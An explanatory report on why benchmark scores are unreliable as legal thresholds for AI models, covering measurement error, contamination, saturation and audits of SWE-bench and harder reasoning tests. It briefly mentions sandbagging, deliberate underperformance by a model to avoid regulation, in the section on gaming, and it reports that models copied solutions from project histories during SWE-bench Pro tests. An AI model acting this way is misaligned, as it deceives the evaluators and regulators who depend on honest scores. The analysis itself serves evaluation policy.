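# Why benchmark scores make unreliable legal thresholds for AI models

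## What a legal threshold needs and what a benchmark score measures

Some AI laws place extra duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents or guarding the model's files against theft. These duties cost money and most AI models pose no comparable danger, so such a law needs a rule for which models it covers. The rule could use a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For example, a statute could cover every model that scores at least 70% on a named benchmark. This is appealing because a score describes what a model can do, while the main alternative, a limit on training computation, describes only how the developer made it. But the meaning of a score can change while the statute stays the same, because test questions leak and models in general improve.

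### Screening triggers and release decisions

A legal threshold can serve two different purposes. A screening trigger is an easy-to-run test that determines which models get closer scrutiny, without determining whether they are dangerous. A release threshold determines whether a developer may put a model on the market.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users as a screening trigger. An online platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of its service, although having that many users isn't treated as proof of harm. Heim and Koessler (2024) use this example in *Training Compute Thresholds* to explain a trade-off. An easily measured quantity gives developers legal certainty about whether they are covered, while a quantity closer to the actual risk aims the duties at the right models, and a single measure rarely does both. They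 conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator or running further tests, and that heavier duties should wait for a better measure.

Errors also have different consequences for a screening trigger and a release line. If a screening trigger wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody examines that model further, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. An error in a release line either keeps a harmless product off the market or lets a dangerous one onto it, and no later check corrects the mistake.

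### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three types of threshold by what each one measures.

A compute threshold is set in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a count of operations, not a measure of speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI processor, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the figure in the EU AI Act, would need about 53,000 A100s running for a week.

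A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, as shown by tests. For example, it could be set at the ability to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A legal threshold set at a benchmark score is a capability threshold.

A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

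Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a rough guide to capability, and capability as an imperfect guide to risk, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore argue that compute should serve as an initial filter, never as the condition for going ahead with a risky activity, and that capability should be the main trigger for additional safety measures. Risk would be the ideal basis for such decisions, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis.

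Expert opinion broadly follows this division. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part.

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
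| Compute should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should show when more safety measures are due | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide on deployment | 0.79 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

Support for compute as a screen was weak overall, with private-sector respondents leaning slightly against it (−0.17) and all others leaning in favour (0.79). The experts supported capability thresholds, but they agreed just as firmly (1.21) that the limitations of existing evaluations make such thresholds hard to set and apply. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable instrument at all, so its results probably overstate support for all three types.

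### Five tests for a legal trigger

Heim and Koessler compare possible measures against a list of useful properties, and the survey covered a similar list. Five matter most for a number in a statute: developers can know it in advance, it is cheap to apply, outsiders can check it, its meaning stays stable between revisions of the law, and it is hard to game.

Developers need to know in advance whether a model will meet a legal threshold because some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, make sense only if they start during training. They can calculate training compute from the plan for the training run, but they can't measure a benchmark score until there is a model to test, and Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of capability highly unreliable. This is a much smaller problem for a law whose duties all begin at release.

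A multiple-choice benchmark with automatic marking takes little work to run, which suits a regulator who must sift many models to find a few. Heim and Koessler call capability evaluation laborious, but they have comprehensive testing in mind. A benchmark is less thorough than such testing, and they add that tests that are easy to run may also be easy to game.

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts agreed most with the one that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Benchmarks have an advantage here over training compute, because anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it, while outsiders checking compute depend on records from the developer or its cloud provider. Before release, however, outsiders need the developer's cooperation, and both sides need to run the test the same way. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards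 and Technology (NIST) was still seeking comments on a draft guide to such testing, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A stable threshold keeps the same meaning for as long as the law is unchanged. The experts wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues took to mean that regulators should update them often. But amendments take time, and until one passes, the old number has to pick out roughly the models its drafters had in mind. Heim and Koessler give capability benchmarks as an example of a measure that may become outdated quickly. They expect compute thresholds to become outdated too, but gradually, as better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of compute.

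The last property is resistance to gaming. Developers normally want high scores for marketing, but once a high score brings legal duties, a developer near the threshold has a reason to want a low one. Deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it by itself, is called sandbagging. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower its model's score on one benchmark without much loss of ability elsewhere, whereas cutting the training compute would generally make the model worse. They conclude that capability evaluations are not yet suitable as an initial filter and should be used after one.

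### How a benchmark produces a score

The evaluator gives each task to the model through a harness, the software that runs the model during a test and sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. A marking rule turns each answer into a number, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the score is the average of these numbers.

Every step involves choices that affect the result. Heim and Koessler note that slight changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. Tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, involve even more choices. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), mentions the design of the software around the model and the set-up of the closed environment in which it works. A statute that gives a benchmark and a percentage but does not specify the harness therefore leaves its threshold partly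 undefined.

GPQA Diamond, for example, tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing every answer earns 25% on average. A model that knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score about 70%.

Suppose a law covers every model that scores 70% or more on this test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of the model's ability over the whole pool, and it has a standard error. For answers marked right or wrong, with p for the score and n for the number of questions, the formula is:

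standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.70 × 0.30/198) ≈ 0.033

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 6 percentage points, so a model that scores exactly 70% might have a true ability anywhere from about 64% to 76%. On the same assumptions, a model with a true ability of 66% has roughly a one-in-eight chance of scoring at least 70%, and a model at 74% has about a one-in-ten chance of scoring below it. Reducing the margin to 1 point would require about 8,000 questions.

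Even this margin can be too small. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets them wrong together. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

NIST's report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes, in ExecutiveGov's summary, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. A law could refer only to these 198 questions and make no claim about a larger pool, but the legislator would then need a separate argument that success on them has something to do with danger. Some chance would also remain, because many models vary their answers from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such statistics, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two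 different models. Averaging over repeated runs removes this part of the error but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. The statute would therefore have to fix the number of runs as well, or a developer could repeat the test and submit the lowest result.

### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data or accessible to the model during the test. Contamination raises the score without raising the ability. If a model could answer 60% of the 198 questions without having seen them, but about 50, a typical mix of easy and hard, have leaked into its training data and it has memorised the answers, it scores 70% and passes the threshold.

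Leaked answers can push a model's score over the threshold, so that the law covers a model that lacks the ability in question. This false positive is tolerable if the threshold only triggers closer scrutiny, which should expose the error. Leaks can also distort the threshold itself, which is harder to notice. If the regulator chooses 70% because a worrying model scored 70%, and leaked answers supplied ten of those points, then an equally able model that hasn't seen the answers scores 60% and isn't covered. Leaks have already weakened at least one prominent benchmark, the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

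The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions stay hidden from developers and the public. NIST started such a programme in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them, which can happen even if no test material has leaked. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and approach the highest level anyone has observed on the test. If the scores are alike but far from the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a later generation of models may end. Saturation hides real differences in ability, unlike contamination, which makes models appear to have abilities they lack. For example, two models that both score 96%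 may perform very differently on harder work that the test does not contain.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They then convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²). An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

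That count depends heavily on one convention. They use the square root of the number of questions in the error formula, instead of the number itself, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. For a 198-question test on which the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 91%, this gives an index of about 0.91, "very high". Using the full 198 would give about 0.28, "low". In their own check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class after this change, although the order of the benchmarks hardly moved. The ranking, in which larger tests tend to be less saturated, is therefore much more robust than the count of 29.

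They also found no meaningful difference between public tests and tests with hidden data. Only four of the 60 tests had hidden data, too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is expected because hiding the data keeps answers from leaking without making easy questions harder.

As a benchmark saturates, a fixed legal threshold starts to treat unlike models alike. A score of 70% may single out a handful of leading models in the year a legislature adopts it. As training methods improve, smaller and cheaper models reach the same score, and the law covers more and more of them, including those of start-ups and university groups, without distinguishing them from the strongest models. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the law. If the ability itself is dangerous, a small model that has it should be covered, and the growing number of covered models accurately reflects the risk.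 If the law is meant for the few most capable models of the day, the old threshold no longer singles them out. Heim and Koessler give a reason to move even a threshold that tracks ability, which is that society may learn to defend itself, so that the same ability poses less risk later.

Raising the threshold helps only while there is room above it. On a 198-question test, a 95% threshold is about ten questions short of a perfect score, and the sampling margin alone is six questions.

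An old benchmark may also drop out of use while the law still refers to it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The strongest models already scored close to the maximum on both. That may not be the only reason for the omission, since developers also leave out tests because of cost or marketing. A regulator whose threshold relied on either test would have to require developers to run it, or run it itself, for the very models the law was meant to identify.

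## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test weakened by leaked and faulty problems

From August 2024 until early 2026, AI developers commonly used SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models repair software. OpenAI also used it as one of several tests for whether a model had reached the "medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety policy, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI later abandoned the test and published its reasons, which describe in unusual detail the faults that would have affected any regulation relying on it.

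### How the test works

Each problem comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user of one of 12 open-source Python projects reported a fault or asked for a change, and a programmer wrote a fix and tests to check it. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

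The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model can't see while it works on the problem. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group passed before and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes. The tests and the original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

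The original programmer wrote each problem's tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject another that works just as well. In one problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the tests pass only if the code produces a warning with an exact wording that appears nowhere in the report. To remove such cases, OpenAI and the developers of the original SWE-bench asked 93 programmers to check 1,699 of its problems. Three people examined each one, and a single serious objection was enough to exclude it. They excluded 68.3% and drew the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set.

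The annotators expected 91% of the 500 problems to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. Nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

The best score was 74.9% by August 2025 and 80.9% six months later. The slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It published its answer on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

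The audit covered the 138 of the 500 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. In about 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one problem call a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem's report never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In about 26, the tests checked for something the report didn't mention. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered two further faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven or so had other defects.

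These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct answer and all other problems were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the original fixes would score 83.6%. The record in February 2026 was just below that level, but an Anthropic model has since reached 93.9%. That model failed about 30 problems, so even if all of them were among the 82, it must have passed more than 50 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

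A model could score above 84% without having seen the answers. A faulty test may still accept some correct solutions, and o3 may have passed some of these problems in some of its 64 runs. A good programmer might choose the name `get_annotation` because it suits the function or resembles other names in the project. Still, a score above 84% needs an explanation, and one possibility is that the model had seen the answers.

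The count of 82 is open to dispute. It may be too low, because OpenAI reviewed only problems that o3 tended to fail. If o3 had seen the fix for a faulty problem and passed it every time, the audit would have missed it. On the other hand, Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that only 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty. They looked at 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best systems had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, OpenAI's 138 problems would have included 48 faulty ones, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found faults in a larger share of the hard problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page describing the organisation's own runs of the test, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the older estimate.

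Tests can also be too lenient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four programmers who maintain three of the projects to review patches that had passed, and they would have rejected many of the patches (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). Different problems can therefore lower or raise a score on this benchmark, and their effects need not cancel out.

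### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first noticed the leaks in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning contained the parameter's name and the correct Django version for it, 4.1.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each problem, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model graded how much each answer revealed. All three models questioned could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. Gemini could give details of the description and the changed lines of code from a problem's identification number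 alone.

The experiment shows that models had been exposed to some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published striking examples but didn't say how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. The interrogator also had the answers and might have hinted at them, although OpenAI used another model to check for this.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more gradual probe. Human experts split each report into pieces, from general to specific, and the researchers give the model one more piece in each round, without access to the code. They then record whether it recalls nothing, the names of the affected files, the logic of the fix or the patch itself. Recalling the patch gives the model the whole answer, while recalling a file name only saves it some searching. File names are also easy to guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an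 earlier experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for the benchmark and up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark.

### How answers leak and how evaluators detect it

The simplest way for a problem to leak is for a model to train on a copy of it. Developers train models on public code, and the benchmark's problems come from 12 popular public projects. Half of the problems date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that every current model has trained on the projects, and probably on the issue reports too.

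Answers also leak through release notes, tutorials and discussions that describe a fix in other words, and through later versions of the project, which contain the fix itself. Django's release notes list the `edit_only` parameter, so an AI developer could delete the whole benchmark from its training data and still teach the model that answer.

Synthetic data, or training material generated by a model, is a third route. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspect that it affected one mathematics model. The model did much worse on new problems than on a public test, yet showed little sign of having been trained on the test questions. Its developers had used synthetic data to train the system that graded its reasoning steps, and that data may have passed on the correct reasoning without the questions.

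Finally, a model with tools can look for the answer during the test. A software project normally keeps a record of all its past changes, so if the evaluator copies the full record, the fix is in the same folder as the problem. Epoch AI therefore blocks network access and deletes all changes made after the problem was reported. This is the only one of the four routes that an evaluator can close without knowing anything about the training data.

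Researchers disagree about whether hints in the problem text are a flaw. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier study which found that, for 32.67% of successful patches, the problem report or its comments already contained the solution. Brand and Denain reply that users often suggest a fix when they report a problem, so a realistic test should include such suggestions.

The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data for long runs of words that match the test. Only the developer can do this, and the search misses paraphrases. Outsiders can instead measure the probability a model assigns to the test's text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. However, these probabilities aren't available for most commercial models.

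Another test for memorisation is to give the model part of a problem and see whether it can complete the rest. *ASAD* (2026) reports that earlier work of this kind used Defects4J, an older collection of software faults, and found that newer models handled it much like code they hadn't seen. The paper also cites its own best repair rate on Defects4J, only 32.5%, as evidence against memorisation. That argument is weak, because a model that had memorised a tenth of the answers would also score far below 100%.

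Evaluators can also look for leaks by comparing a model's results on problems from before and after its training. If it does much better on the earlier ones, leaks are a likely cause. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeats a claim from the original SWE-bench paper that difficulty did not vary with the date of the fix. This was useful evidence for 2023 models, but it is weak evidence for a 2026 model because the benchmark has no problems from after October 2023 to use for comparison.

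*DDBench* (2026) checked for memorisation on a newer benchmark of faults in distributed systems, using a check by date and a comparison of patches. Of 204 successful patches, 44 shared no line with the original fix and many others overlapped with it only partly. The paper found no strong evidence of memorisation, but notes that such a comparison can't rule it out. A model that has memorised the idea of a fix can still express it in different code.

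### GSM1k: a newly written twin test

The best way to measure score inflation is to write a second test of equal difficulty that no model can have seen. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

Human annotators wrote 2,108 candidate problems without help from language models, following the mix of solution lengths in GSM8K. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. After a final review, the team removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

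Three checks suggested that the tests were equally hard. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models nevertheless lost up to 8 percentage points on the new test. Nearly every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models showed this gap. The leading models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may solve such problems whether or not they have seen them, or that their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in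 its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone.

Even the affected models had real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Leaked questions also did not explain the whole gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Developers can also raise a score by training on similar problems, or by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the test. A legal rule that only banned test questions from training data would still allow both practices.

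The top models of mid-2024 already scored above 95% on GSM8K, so the experiment can't show what happens on harder tests. Results on coding tests are less reassuring. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the problems it identified as contaminated from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the ten best systems, which fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On problems the annotators had expected to take one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter problems. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder test in several programming languages, the largest fall was 55.9%.

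*BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as problems become harder. For SWE-bench Verified, this conclusion rests on a small sample, because only about 40 of the 500 problems are in the one-to-four-hour group. The fall in a score after problems are removed may also overstate how much the score was inflated, since a strong model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. Still, seven of the ten systems used recent Claude models, and their scores fell by 8–11%, so it isn't safe to assume that the reassuring GSM8K result for leading models also holds for coding.

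Some developers now make such corrections themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the suspect problems out of its headline scores. This makes the scores more credible but harder to use as a legal threshold, because if each developer removes the problems its own model has memorised, different companies' scores are based on different sets of problems.

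### How much inflation would change a legal decision

Suppose a law covers every model that scores at least 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and leaked answers add 8 points to a model's score. The leak changes whether the law applies only for models that would otherwise score between 62% and 70%. For comparison, the statistical margin of error on a 500-problem test is about 4 points either way for scores near 70%.

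The error wouldn't last long for the strongest models. The best score rose from 33.2% to 74.9% in a year, about 3.5 points a month, so the leading developers crossed an 8-point band in less than three months. The error would matter more for smaller developers, whose models reach an old threshold later and may stay near it. Inflated scores on GSM8K came mostly from such models. If the same holds elsewhere, leaks would bring weaker models under the law early without affecting the strongest models, which it was written for.

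Leaks inflate some models' scores more than others, so no single correction works for all of them. Raising the threshold from 70% to 78% would work only if leaks added 8 points to every score. The ten systems that *BenchChecker* examined show this variation. If a score of 80% fell by 11.8%, it would become 70.6%, which passes a 70% threshold but fails one of 75%. If it fell by 5%, it would become 76% and pass both.

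The choice of harness can change scores even more. Brand and Denain measured a score of 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 model using Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using another harness. A law that guarded against contamination but did not specify a harness would address only the smaller problem.

To meet a high threshold such as 90%, a model would have to pass at least 32 of the 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty. Passing them could depend on how much of the original fixes the model had seen, as well as on how well it could program.

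### SWE-bench Pro: the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to the new test and described the change in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The new test addressed both known weaknesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The original fixes average 107 lines of code. To discourage training on the answers, they took 731 public problems and 858 held-out ones from projects under licences that make commercial reuse legally awkward. They bought the code for another 276 from start-up companies and kept it private. To make the marking fairer, they added written requirements and the names of any functions the tests would call.

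Their results show how much a score depends on such choices. GPT-5, in its "high" setting, obtained four very different scores:

| Problems and conditions | Solved |
|---|---|
| Public set, main results | 41.8% |
| Public set, $2 cost limit | 25.9% |
| Public set, $2 cost limit, without the added requirements and names | 8.4% |
| Commercial set | 15.7% |

The score on the commercial set may be low partly because its problems had not leaked. But nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues had done with GSM1k, so the gap between the scores does not measure contamination.

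The public set was a recommended test for less than a year. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise probably comes from differences in test conditions. The 23.3% matches the score Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 in its "medium" setting under the $2 limit, but the best model in their main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, already scored 43.6%. Measured from that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57.

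OpenAI had also audited the public set. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious problems. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken (27.4% of the set). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged problem, and based on their verdicts, 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable.

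The best score is again higher than these faults would seem to allow. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 problems, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers considered broken. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since for about 69 of the 249, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests accepted incomplete work. That still leaves at least 36 passes on problems with unclear instructions or overly strict tests.

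Good guesses may explain some of these, and leaked answers may explain others. OpenAI had earlier found contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, although it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified. Models also found answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, reports altering the official test files before use for the same reason.

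OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it. It recommended no other public test and called for new ones that experienced programmers would write from scratch. A legislature that had followed OpenAI's advice in February 2026 would have had to amend its law again by the summer, with no agreed benchmark to use as a replacement.

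## FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam: how long hard tests last

SWE-bench Verified drew its problems from public code, so the answers were on the internet before the test existed. The designers of several mathematics and reasoning tests tried to avoid this by collecting new questions and keeping some or all of them private. They also made the questions far too hard for the models of the day. Their tests give a better idea of how long a benchmark can last when its designers plan for leaks and fast progress.

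### What the tests ask

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Specialists wrote the problems for the test, and each has an answer that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess, such as a large number. The hardest group, Tier 4, started with 50 research-level problems. Epoch AI has published only a few samples, but OpenAI, which paid for much of the work, has access to many of the unpublished problems.

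The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests require almost no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes rules such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest shape. The rule changes from task to task, so memorised answers to old tasks should help little. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules.

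ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The model has to find out what its actions do and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared and capped at 1. If the human needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model scores 25% for that level. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so a model needs to do better than the average player to score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

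Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from experts in many academic subjects. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed, and kept a private set to check whether models had merely learned the public questions.

### How fast the scores rose

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Interval |
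|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set of 43 problems) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 5 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | below 10% (January 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) | 20 months |

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said that FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 had both reached their ceiling. The ARC-AGI-3 claim depends on a second, much higher score for the same model.

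Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose unevenly. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary by Alberto, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later in July, and Astra reached 62.7% at the start of September. A regulator who reviewed a threshold on this test once a year could have missed the entire rise.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer than FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2. Its best score rose by less than 3 points a month on average, compared with more than 6 for each of the other two. One plausible reason is that it covers many subjects, so progress in one raises only part of the score. Wrong answers in the marking key would also keep scores down, as faulty tasks did on the coding tests, so lasting longer doesn't prove that a test is good.

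A high score can also come from a system that has little in common with the leading models. Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and training and testing together took just over four hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the processor used at most about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A law that covered every model above 70% on this test would cover this one, even though it can only solve ARC puzzles. The same model solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so a 70% threshold on that test would not yet cover it.

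### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Four tests are too few to show whether hard tests usually last such a short time. The broadest evidence comes from the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear marking rules and current scores. They then added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 include FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI.

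This selection probably makes benchmarks look more durable than they are, because a test that developers abandoned after a few months would rarely appear in five reports.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant, although age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The figure for young benchmarks matters more to a legislator than the trend, because it means a recently published test has a substantial chance of already being saturated.

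Several features that people expect to protect a test from saturation made no clear difference. Tests with written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and tests with varied wording were no less saturated than those built from templates. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months, compared with 49 for English-only tests. Widely cited tests were no more saturated than others after adjusting for age.

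Tests written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example that remained unsaturated. That example is now out of date. The leaderboards they quote list models from 2025, such as GPT-5, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

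The study found that private test data made no clear difference. It included only four private tests, but the score histories above suggest the same. The questions behind the official ARC-AGI scores and nearly all of FrontierMath's questions are unpublished, yet models still went from almost zero to near the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2.

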